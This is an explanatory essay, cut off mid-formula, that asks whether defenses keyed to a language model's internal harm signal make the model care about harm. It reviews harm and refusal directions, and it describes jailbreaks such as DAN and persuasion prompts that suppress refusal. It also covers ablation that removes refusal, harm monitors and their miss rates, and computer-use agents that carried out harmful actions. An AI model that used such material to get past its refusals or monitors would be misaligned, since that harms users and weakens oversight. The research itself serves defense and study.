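# Do Defenses Built on a Model's Internal Sense of Harm Make It Care About Harm?

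## The harm signal, the refusal signal and two readings of a defense

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, but users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. Some researchers have therefore looked for safeguards inside the model. A model's internal activity differs between text it represents as harmful and text it represents as harmless, and this difference is the *harm signal*. A *harm-keyed defense* is a safeguard that acts on the harm signal and not only on the wording of the model's reply.

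In a jailbreak called DAN, for "do anything now", the user tells the model to play a character who follows no rules, and then asks the character for, say, bomb-making instructions. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took DAN prompts that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and measured the model's internal activity after it had read the prompt but before it began to answer. The harm signal was high, as it is for a blunt harmful request, but the *refusal signal*, the internal activity that leads a model to decline, was low. The model had registered the request as harmful but answered it anyway. Not every jailbreak works like this (one that hides the request in computer code keeps both signals low), but this one suggests a repair. Chua and colleagues trained the model further so that the refusal signal rises whenever the harm signal does, which they call coupling,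 and far fewer jailbreaks then worked on it.

One could say that the repaired model has come to care about the people a bomb would hurt, because it used to detect the harm and comply anyway, and now it refuses when it detects the harm. One could also say that engineers have merely connected its harm signal to its refusal signal. To judge between these descriptions, one needs to know what the two signals are.

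### Activations, directions and steering

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, typically several thousand, called activations. Each layer adds to these numbers, partly by drawing on the activations of earlier tokens, so the activations at the last word of a request can carry information about the whole request. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

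A list of four thousand numbers is also a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which researchers can read or change a concept, such as harmfulness or refusal. The usual way to find one is a subtraction. Chua and colleagues took 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, recorded the activations *h* at the same layer and the same token position for each, and computed

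*v* = (average of *h* over the harmful prompts) − (average of *h* over the harmless prompts),

scaling *v* to length one. The dot product of *h* and *v* for a new request measures how far its activations extend along the direction. Note that the subtraction collects everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

Steering is the matching intervention. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, and observes what the model writes. A negative α pushes the activations the other way. Ablation deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v*. These interventions are useful because a reading is only a correlation. If moving the activations along *v* changes the model's behavior, then the direction plays some part in producing that behavior.

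### Refusal training

Models learn to refuse in a second stage of training. A developer first trains a base model to predict a very large body of text, then trains it on a much smaller set of examples of good conduct. Each round of refusal training targets the model's replies. The first uses examples that pair harmful requests with replies that decline them. In a further round, the developer often supplies two replies to the same request and adjusts the model toward the better one.

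In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much this second training adds, using OLMo-3, an open model whose makers publish its intermediate versions. The measure was the cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model, compared with about 0.012 for two unrelated directions. Directions for moral content, derived from stories and ethics questions, kept a cosine of about 0.76 across the first stage of the second training and hardly changed after that. So the base model already distinguished moral from neutral text, and most of the refusal direction came from the later training.

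Andy Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones, at the tokens that follow the user's instruction. Ablating the resulting direction made chat models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The claim of a single direction now needs some qualification, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or lack of detail in the request. These directions differ geometrically, but steering along any of them has much the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

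The DAN case would be hard to explain if the refusal direction were also a direction of harmfulness, because a model could not then register harm without also becoming more likely to refuse. It was natural to assume the two were the same, since the recipe compares harmful requests with harmless ones.

### How Zhao and colleagues separated the two

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat versions of three open models, Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2. Chat software wraps each user message in a template that adds a few fixed marker tokens after the user's last word. When the researchers deleted those markers, the models refused the same harmful instructions much less often. This suggested that refusal forms at the markers, after the model has processed the request. The researchers therefore compared the activations at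 the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, markers included.

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so these cases cannot distinguish a harm signal from a refusal signal. The researchers therefore looked at a model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused, all plain requests without a jailbreak. They built one reference cluster from refused harmful instructions and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster each mistake was closer to.

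At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Accepted harmful instructions lay near the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions lay near the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the mistakes grouped instead by whether the model went on to accept or refuse, so accepted harmful instructions lay among the accepted harmless ones. The researchers also checked neighboring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models.

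This is suggestive, but Zhao and colleagues themselves noted a counterargument. The activations at the end of the prompt may also encode harmfulness, and the model may accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the harmfulness by then. The clusters would look the same in that case.

Zhao and colleagues used steering to try to distinguish a harm direction from a refusal direction. They took the first from the last token of the instruction and the second from the end of the prompt, and they report that the cosine between them is only about 0.1 in Llama2. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction, such as a request for a cake recipe, made the model refuse. The refusals alone can't show which direction represents harm, because the model would give the same apology whether it registered the cake as dangerous or was pushed directly toward apologizing.

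The *reply inversion* test distinguishes between these two possibilities. The researchers kept the instruction but embedded it in a question that asked whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because the agreeable word now goes with a harmful request and the negative word with a harmless one. These are the outcomes Zhao and colleagues give for their two running examples, with the plain request for comparison.

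| Prompt | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to make a cake | A recipe | Added: refusal | Added: refusal |
| Could the cake request cause harm? | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Could the bomb request cause harm? | "Certainly" | Reversed: "No" | Added: "No" |

Adding the harm direction turns a recipe into an apology in the first row and "No" into "Certainly" in the second. The paper's interpretation is that the direction changes whether the model registers the request as harmful, which could explain both results. Merely pushing the model toward negative words could not produce both.

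The test gives only limited evidence about whether steering along the refusal direction changes the model's judgment of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it generally does not, because the answer about the cake stays "No". But a push toward negative words would also produce "No", so the second row would be the same whether or not the judgment had changed. In the third row, the steering changes the answer about harm from right to wrong. The natural explanation is that it pushes toward "No" regardless of the question, which fits their view that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal directly. If so, the test cannot show what happened to the judgment.

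Two further findings support the same conclusion as the clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that several types of jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal, and that the harm signal stayed large for some of these, which is the DAN pattern. When they adversarially retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the harm signal hardly changed.

### What "refusal" means in the inversion test

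Readers of the paper's online summary questioned the word "refusal". In the plain steering experiment, the refusal rate is the share of replies that contain stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the inversion test, it seemed to be the share of "No" replies. One reader objected that a "No" there isn't a refusal, because it answers the question. The reader suggested that if adding the refusal direction makes the model answer when a real refusal would mean declining to, the direction may not govern refusal.

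The authors confirmed that they measured the rate of "No". They said the direction's name describes its function. Steering along it brings out words with a refusing sense, and the context determines which words. They hypothesized that models learn during fine-tuning to use those words to refuse. They accepted that this might be shallower than what the reader meant by true refusal, and left open whether a model encodes any general concept of declining to answer. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between two words. The authors expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still say something like "No".

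If the refusal signal mainly pushes the model toward certain words, then a defense that ties the harm signal to the refusal signal links registering harm to producing those words. It is a separate question whether the defense also makes anything in the model weigh against the harm itself.

### Later tests of the separation

The geometric part of the result has held up in newer models. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three models with seven to nine billion parameters in conversations that move toward a harmful goal in small steps. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart from the models' internal states as they went on, and the harm directions stayed only weakly aligned with refusal.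 However, they measured refusal indirectly, using the difference between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, and they did no steering.

In newer models, the evidence that the harm direction changes a model's answer about harm is mixed. When Reblitz-Richardson reran the inversion test, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result failed a stricter test that used pushes of equal size along random directions as a control. In that test, the harm direction flipped no replies in Llama and if anything moved them toward "safe".

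A supposed harm direction computed at the last token of the instruction can also turn out to reflect mostly which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) followed Zhao and colleagues in computing harm directions there, using small models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the 75, the identity of the last token explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the readings. The likely cause is that 84% of the harmful instructions in the paper's prompt sets ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones, and the subtraction used to compute the direction picked up this difference.

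This doesn't overturn the original finding. A direction that tracked only how a request ends shouldn't change a model's answer from "No" to "Certainly" when the question is whether a cake is dangerous, so the inversion test is some evidence that the direction tracks more than that in the models where the test works. Studies that only measure the direction lack this evidence.

### The concern reading and the reflex reading

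Suppose a model has a harm signal partly separate from its refusal signal, and engineers tie its conduct to the harm signal. They might do this through coupling or with a detector such as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, which monitors the harm signal and can cut off a reply. This defense has two rival readings. On the *concern reading*, it moves the model toward caring about the people who would be harmed. On the *reflex reading*, it adds a fixed response to an internal cue but no care for anyone.

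Both sides can accept all the measurements so far. Someone who favors the concern reading can point out that the harm signal is a better basis for action than the wording of a request. The signal can survive rewording that defeats refusal training, and even retraining that removes the refusals. In Qwen2.5-14B, it affects the model's answers when asked about harm. On this reading, a model that declines because it registers harm does so for something closer to the right reason than one that declines because a request resembles its training examples. In the DAN case, the model seems to recognize harm without being moved by it, and coupling closes that gap.

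The same case can also support the reflex reading. If a model can register harm in its activations without any effect on what it does, then registering harm is not yet caring about it, and whether the model cares depends on what the engineers add. Coupling adds a link to the refusal signal, and the inversion test suggests that this signal is largely a push toward words like "Sorry" and "No". On this reading, a more accurate cue makes the reflex more reliable, but it is still one response to one cue.

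The main question is whether tying the harm signal to the refusal signal makes harm count in how the model chooses among actions generally, or only triggers refusal. (What caring would require beyond the former is a question for moral psychology as much as for engineering.) Both readings predict the same behavior when harm arrives as a request and refusing is the right thing to do, so more tests of that kind cannot show which is correct, however many jailbreaks they include.

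The two readings predict different conduct in situations where the model hasn't been trained to refuse. Suppose a model is partway through a legitimate task, such as clearing out old accounts, and finds a note showing that one deletion will cut off somebody's medical supplies. Refusing the whole task would be clumsy, and going ahead with the deletion would be worse. If the concern reading is right, the harm signal should lead the model to respond in a way that fits the situation, for instance by skipping that account and telling the user why. If the reflex reading is right, the model should either carry on as before or give a stock refusal in the wrong place. The difference matters in practice because developers now let models act on their own for long stretches, and they cannot write training examples for every harm a model might run into.

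There is a little evidence about what harm signals do apart from triggering refusal. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers strongly amplified harm recognition without altering the refusal signal. Llama3.1 rarely refused, unlike the steered models of Zhao and colleagues. In 90.5% of cases it wrote something negative with warnings attached. The proposed explanation is that the input broke no rule, so the refusal mechanism stayed inactive. A proponent of the concern reading might cite this as support, since a warning is more fitting than a refusal when nobody has asked for anything forbidden. But models can learn to write warnings in training just as they learn to refuse, and the experimenters had produced the harm signal themselves.

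Evidence from models carrying out tasks is less favorable. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, in tasks where going ahead would harm someone. The agents held back when the user had stated the harm, but went ahead when it appeared only on the screen. Even agents that saw the evidence and recognized the harm did not reliably stop. In one setup, the fact that made the action harmful was in an email that the task gave the agents no reason to open. Across two sets of runs, they opened the email 0% and 6% of the time, and took the harmful action 98.7% and 92.7% of the time. In the nine runs where they did open it, they stopped in eight. Most of the failures in this setup occurred because the agents never read the email, so tying refusal more tightly to the harm signal would not have prevented them.

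## What the harm signal detects

A defense based on the harm signal can move a model toward caring about people only if the signal is related to people getting hurt. But the requests researchers label "harmful" when looking for the signal often involve pornography and pirated software as well as bombs.

The signal could be detecting at least three things. On the *injury hypothesis*, it rises when the model represents a request as likely to hurt someone. On the *forbidden-type hypothesis*, it rises when a request is of a kind assistants usually decline, whether or not anyone would get hurt (a request for help getting around an unjust rule can be of this kind). On the *vocabulary hypothesis*, it rises when a request contains alarming words such as "bomb" or "kill". The concern reading is right only if the injury hypothesis, or something close to it, is true. If the signal marks forbidden types,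 a defense built on it makes the model follow its developer's rules more reliably, which is useful but isn't concern for anyone.

### Why the subtraction leaves this open

A simplified model shows the problem. Suppose a request's activations depend on three yes-or-no features: whether it would injure someone (*I*), whether it is of a forbidden type (*F*), and whether it contains alarming words (*W*). Each feature, when present, adds its own direction to a baseline:

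*h* = *h*₀ + *I*·*a* + *F*·*b* + *W*·*c*

Subtracting the average for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set then gives

*v* = Δ*I*·*a* + Δ*F*·*b* + Δ*W*·*c*

where Δ*I* is the share of harmful prompts that would injure someone minus the share of harmless prompts that would, and likewise for Δ*F* and Δ*W*. If the harmful prompts ask for bombs and the harmless ones ask for cakes, all three differences are close to 1, and *v* is roughly *a* + *b* + *c*. If the three directions are perpendicular, a new request with any one of the features will score above a request with none. The researcher calls *v* the harm direction, but nothing in the arithmetic picks out harm.

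Better prompt sets help with part of this. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless one asks for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. Such pairs reduce Δ*W*. But they kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so forbiddenness still separates the two sets almost perfectly. The cannabis and tomato prompts arguably differ in forbiddenness but hardly at all in injury.

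### Five requests on which the hypotheses disagree

To tell the hypotheses apart, we need requests in which injury, prohibition and alarming words occur separately. The table lists each hypothesis's prediction for the harm signal, relative to its level for an ordinary request.

| Request | Injury | Forbidden type | Vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How do I build a bomb to set off in a crowded station? | High | High | High |
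| Write a timetable for giving my mother two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every two hours, day and night. | High | Low | Low |
| Give me an activation key for Photoshop. | Low | High | Low |
| How do I bake bread? | Low | Low | Low |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Low | Low | High |

The timetable adds up to 12 grams a day, three times the usual adult maximum, and could destroy the mother's liver, but writing medication timetables is ordinary work for an assistant. The Photoshop key costs a company a sale but injures nobody, and killing a Python process only stops a program.

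Standard prompt sets consist mostly of requests like the bomb and the bread, for which all three hypotheses make the same prediction. A direction can therefore separate these sets perfectly without providing evidence for one hypothesis over another. The signal may also be a mixture of the properties the hypotheses propose, in which case the other three requests would show how much each property contributes.

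*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses a similar grid to study how models behave, sorting requests by whether the wording is risky and whether the outcome would be. When the two don't match, models make two familiar mistakes. They answer dangerous requests that are worded innocently, and they refuse harmless requests that are worded alarmingly. The paper's working assumption is that safety training makes models rely too much on wording. The harm signal doesn't necessarily have the same fault, because it can classify a request correctly even when the model's reply is wrong.

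### How much of the signal is vocabulary

Some of the best evidence that wording affects the harm signal comes from an untrained model. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace followed OLMo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from random weights to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint, they computed a harm direction for each of seven categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They scored each direction on new prompts from the same sources by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

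The score was expected to climb during training, but it was already about 0.9 or higher at the start. A network with random weights has learned nothing about bombs, but it gives every token its own list of numbers, so prompts that use different words get different activations. The subtraction had probably picked up these differences in wording.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. The early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. They rose unevenly during training and were high again by the last stages. So word cues seem to account for most of the early success, but the harm signal in the finished model still works when the vocabulary changes.

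Any single high score should be treated with some caution. When they shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random as a control, the average score was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs at later checkpoints landed far from 0.5. A trained model's activations are so well organized that a meaningless split of the prompts can happen to line up with some real distinction.

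*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found similar shortcuts in finished models. Classifiers trained on the activations at the last token of a prompt sorted new prompts from the same datasets with over 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly above 95%. On unfamiliar datasets, the accuracy of the activation classifiers often collapsed. One trained on activations from Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified 99.4% of new prompts from the datasets used to train it, but recognized only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in another dataset.

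The same researchers also replaced the harmful content in the sentences but kept the wording around it, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B marked nearly four-fifths of these harmless rewrites as malicious, but it classified 96% of them correctly once the researchers rephrased them. The classifier had learned the sentence patterns of its harmful training set, so it could flag a request that contained no alarming words. None of the three hypotheses includes this cue, and the subtraction can pick it up just as easily.

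These failures are stronger evidence against the classifiers than against the models. A classifier learns whatever cue separates its training sets, and the model may still represent harm well along another direction.

The rewording experiment also doesn't show that the harm signal in the finished OLMo model depends on more than vocabulary. A trained model gives synonyms similar activations, so a direction that responded to alarming meanings one word at a time would pass a test that replaces "kill" with "dispatch". It would still misjudge the request to kill a Python process. Harmless requests in violent words are a better test, but the results conflict. Wang and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of such requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, however, the harmless requests that models wrongly refused lay near the harmless cluster.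 Models tend to wrongly refuse requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, so a signal that responded only to vocabulary should have placed many of these requests near the harmful cluster.

The difference may come from where the researchers took their readings, or from punctuation. Given Chang and colleagues' finding about last tokens, the harmless requests may have clustered partly because they ended with similar punctuation. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that for harmful prompts the reading is near zero in the early layers and rises steadily through the middle ones, in four model families and across paraphrases. A signal that needs many layers of processing seems to reflect more than the presence of bad words. But this is limited evidence, because the researchers measured at the last token, where activations carry no information about earlier words until the layers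 have moved it there. Some of the slow rise would therefore appear even if the signal only detected bad words.

On balance, vocabulary contributes to many published harm directions, but in finished models it is probably not all they detect. They may also detect injury or forbidden types of request.

### Categories of risk

The harm signal may register more than one thing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that harm directions may vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, also found a consistent direction for refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for mistaken refusals, such as declining to translate a sentence about chlorine gas, differed by task. A model with many harm directions and one main refusal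 direction would be recognizing several kinds of trouble and responding to them all in the same way. This doesn't favor either remaining hypothesis, because there are many kinds of both injury and prohibition.

The categories of harm do overlap. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate classifier for each of 55 kinds of harm. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation across the 55 classifiers. Maruyama and Pace found more structure among their seven categories. Violence and non-violent crime lay close to the general harm direction, privacy violation lay far from it, and the categories never merged. Some of this structure also appeared when the model's weights were random, so it must come partly from the words and formats of the prompts.

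One of the harms in the 55-way study is tax planning, which the taxonomy lists next to retirement planning under "tailored financial advice". A direction common to weapons and tax planning seems more likely to signal forbidden types of request than injury. But the study compared every category with prompts from Alpaca, so anything that set its harmful questions apart from Alpaca's prompts, whatever their topic, would show up in all 55 classifiers. The classifiers also gave high scores to words like "say" and "top", and their accuracy dropped from about 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.65 on unfamiliar data. The shared direction may therefore partly reflect the dataset.

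Park and colleagues avoided much of this with their matched pairs. They computed a harm direction *v*ₖ for each of 11 categories and a general one *g*, scaled to length one, from pairs pooled across categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction,

*r*ₖ = *v*ₖ − (*v*ₖ · *g*) *g*,

and steered with the remainder. Using the question from the reply inversion test, they asked three models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The remainders for hate and for adult content turned the most answers from "No" to "Certainly" in all three. The one for physical harm had a smaller effect, and those for several other categories had almost none. The three models ranked the categories in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

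The adult-content remainder does more to make a request seem harmful than the physical-harm remainder does, which appears to count against the injury hypothesis. The physical-harm remainder's weaker effect may have another explanation. If physical injury is the core of the general direction, subtracting that direction has already removed most of the injury signal from the remainder. The adult-content result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A pornographic screenplay need not injure anyone, yet adding what is specific to such requests makes the model answer that a harmless prompt could cause harm. The models seem to have learned to apply the word "harm" to what their developers prohibit.

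Park and colleagues also found that most of these remainders increased the reading along the general harm direction in later layers, even though they were perpendicular to it at the layer where they were added. So the model may compute the general signal from more specific ones. If so, a direction computed late in the model could indicate that something is harmful without containing much information about who would get hurt or how.

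### The same goals in different conversations

In their study of long conversations, Husieva and Alvarez also tested whether a harm direction found in one setting works in another. The settings were three ways of generating conversations from the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, paired by topic. They computed a direction for each setting at the final turn. Each direction generally separated harmful from harmless conversations best in its own setting, and transfer to and from one of the three was especially weak. The cosines between the directions were low to moderate.

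Because the directions are computed by subtraction, we would expect them to transfer only partially between settings. If each direction is the sum of a part *m* that all settings share and a part *s* specific to its setting, with all the parts perpendicular, the cosine between two such directions is |*m*|² / (|*m*|² + |*s*|²). This is 0.5 when the parts are equally long and lower when *s* is longer. The specific part could reflect the style of the conversations or a real difference in how the model represents harm that emerges over several turns. Husieva and Alvarez favor the view that harm-related activity occupies a broad region in which each setting has its own direction. Under either explanation, a defense that reads one direction computed from single requests may be measuring something different by the tenth turn.

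One comparison in the study is evidence against the simplest vocabulary account, in which the harm signal only reflects the words used. Harmful and harmless conversations were easiest to tell apart when the model saw the whole history turn by turn. Packing the same text into a single message generally made them harder to tell apart.

The study is carefully designed, but its test set partly measures whether content is prohibited rather than whether it is harmful. Its 50 harmful goals include an atomic bomb and a threat to hurt a former partner, but also a Photoshop activation key and an account of oral sex. A direction that responded only to injury would therefore score lower on this test than one that responded to forbidden types of content.

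### From harmful requests to someone being hurt

Even if a harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests in every setting, that wouldn't show that the model represents someone being hurt. Injury often occurs alongside prohibition, secrecy, and the asker's bad intentions, and the direction could be detecting any of these instead. To support the claim that the model represents injury, researchers would have to vary the injury and hold these other features fixed.

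Work on pain illustrates the controls this requires. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared sentences about five kinds of pain with five kinds of control, each of which shared one property with pain, such as threat without harm or bodily sensation without pain. They also removed the directions along which the controls varied most. They then tested the resulting direction on descriptions of injuries that the person is said not to feel. Painful sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, and painless injuries scored between −0.4 and +0.3, so the direction responds much more to pain than to injury itself. They found it in all 25 models they tested. It was strongest for first-person pain, but it also separated other people's pain from the controls, with AUROC scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

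Models can evidently represent that somebody is in pain, but the one relevant measurement suggests that the harm signal may not draw on this. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, compared the pain direction with the direction separating requests that assistants commonly decline from matched harmless ones. The cosine was at most 0.05 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.03 and 0.04 for random directions. Adding the pain direction to harmless requests moved them toward the declined ones by no more than 7.4% of the gap, about as far as adding a random direction did. However, the comparison does not separate harm from refusal, and it used only 20 declined requests, all mild, which may not have threatened anyone with pain.

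Ferrara also ran an experiment that could be adapted to test the harm signal. He took 20 insults and threats and changed only whether the target was the assistant, a coworker or the user. The readings along the pain direction differed by target, and in the late layers they were higher when the target was a person. If a harm direction represents a victim, readings along it should also change when the victim changes or when there is no victim, for example when someone wants to demolish an empty building.

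Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) show one way to test whether a signal tracks severity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. According to Anthropic's summary, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell as the dose became life-threatening. The wording was almost constant and the request was of a permitted type throughout, so neither alarming vocabulary nor prohibition can explain the change. But the experiment measured emotion directions. The studies of harm directions described here compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and don't test whether the signal is larger for worse injuries.

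The same experiment could be run on a harm direction by varying, for example, the number of people exposed to a gas leak instead of the dose. The test should use permitted requests, like the paracetamol timetable or a question about when to evacuate a building. Developers prohibit help with mass killing more strictly than help with a punch, so if the requests were forbidden ones, a signal that detects forbidden types of request would also rise with severity. The test should also include sentences in which a larger number means less danger, such as one stating how many people have already left, in case the signal merely follows large numbers.

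If the injury hypothesis is right, the reading should rise with the dose and with the number of people still inside. A flat reading at a high level would be hard to interpret, since the signal might already be at its maximum. If the reading stayed near the level for bread while the Photoshop key raised it, the forbidden-type hypothesis would explain the results better.

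## How defenses tie behavior to the harm signal

Engineers have built defenses on the harm signal without first establishing whether it marks injury, forbidden types of request or a mixture. One design uses a monitor that can read the signal and stop the reply. A second trains the model further so that its internal activity breaks down when it begins to write something harmful, and a third trains it to refuse when the signal is high. A fourth leaves the signal alone and removes some of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that the model uses to write harmful replies. This last design is a useful comparison because it shows how much safer a model can become without acting on the harm signal.

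The concern reading of each design depends mainly on whether the model itself or something outside it acts on the harm signal.

### Detecting harm and blocking the reply

Latent Guard, the detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, leaves the model unchanged. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rebuilt it for a re-test and give the recipe. They collected 100 harmful requests that a model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, and recorded the activations at the last token of each instruction. Averaging these gives two reference points at every layer, *μ*⁺ for the harmful requests and *μ*⁻ for the harmless ones. The score of a new request with activations *h* is

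*s* = average over all layers of [cos(*h*, *μ*⁺) − cos(*h*, *μ*⁻)].

Latent Guard flags the request if *s* is zero or more. In a model with three layers and differences of 0.04, −0.01 and 0.03, *s* would be 0.02, so Latent Guard would flag the request. What happens after a flag depends on the software around the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest cutting off the reply. If there is no flag, the model answers as it would without Latent Guard.

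Zhao and colleagues' best-known result concerns persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with an argument for granting it. They tested Latent Guard on prompts that had already jailbroken the model and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They report that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 17.8%. In most of these cases, then, Qwen2's activations indicated that the request was harmful, although the model answered it.

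Latent Guard did much worse in the re-test by Mishra and colleagues, which used 15 models, none of them Qwen2, and 2,248 rewritten prompts. Some were harmful requests in slang, in persuasive framing or inside a jailbreak. Others were harmless requests inside the same kind of jailbreak, or with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal. A detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so the researchers set each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At that setting, the models' own refusals caught a median of 32% of the harmful prompts across the 15 models, compared with 23% for Latent Guard and about 40% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 also did better on persuasion prompts in every model. The 75% may still be correct for Qwen2 and its prompts, but it does not hold in general.

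Mishra and colleagues then moved the reading from the last token of the instruction to the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. The share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard caught rose to 44%, but the move also changed what the detector measures. The first experiments on the separation suggested that activity at the end of the prompt reflects the model's decision more than the harmfulness of the request.

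To check this, the researchers looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, disagree, so that one refuses and the other answers. Among those prompts, let π(A) be the chance that A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, and let π(B) be the same for B. If both scores reflect only the harmfulness of the prompts, and rank them alike, anything that raises π(A) lowers π(B) by the same amount, and

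Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, Π is positive. On a set of prompts collected for this purpose, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening with a refusal gave 0.45. This supports the original separation of harm from refusal in many more models. It also means that the more accurate version of Latent Guard is largely a refusal detector.

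The same pattern held across all 38 detectors in the study. The ones that clearly beat the model's own refusals were the ones whose scores followed the model's decision. Part of their advantage also came from how the study counted refusals, by searching replies for stock phrases. A separate check looked at 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals that were worded differently.

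In all 15 models, a simple classifier trained on the instruction-token activations of 2,000 examples per class recognized harm behind persuasive framing better than one trained on a numerical summary of the same texts. So the activations do contain information about harm that is hard to get from the text in other ways, even if Latent Guard's averages don't extract it.

Other detectors extract more information from internal activity. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) presents SIREN, which combines readings from selected neurons in different layers. It outperformed open guard models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trained parameters. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared classifiers that read a model's activations with monitors that read its text. The text monitors were slightly more accurate, but reading activations took much less computation because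 the model produces them anyway.

Guan and colleagues also show the advantage of keeping the detector separate from the model's behavior. Preference training, which adjusts a model toward the better of two replies, cut the success rate of a jailbreak called AIM from 41% to 3%, averaged over three models. Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions raised it to 44%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded half the time on average after such training. Blocking the replies that an activation classifier flagged reduced this to about 4%. The model was still as likely to write harmful replies, but most no longer reached users.

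### Rerouting harmful activity

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to refuse can still write harmful text once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. They therefore designed circuit breakers to disrupt the internal activity that produces such text, whatever the prompt.

Their method uses two collections of text. The first contains harmful replies, and the second contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. It is hard to get a well-behaved model to process harmful replies because the harmful request triggers a refusal. The researchers therefore deleted the user's request from the training text and kept only the harmful reply.

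They then ran the same text through the original model and through a copy with a small set of additional, trainable weights. Let *h* be the original model's activations at some layer and *h*′ the copy's. Training minimizes

*L* = *c*₁ · max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*₂ · ‖*h* − *h*′‖,

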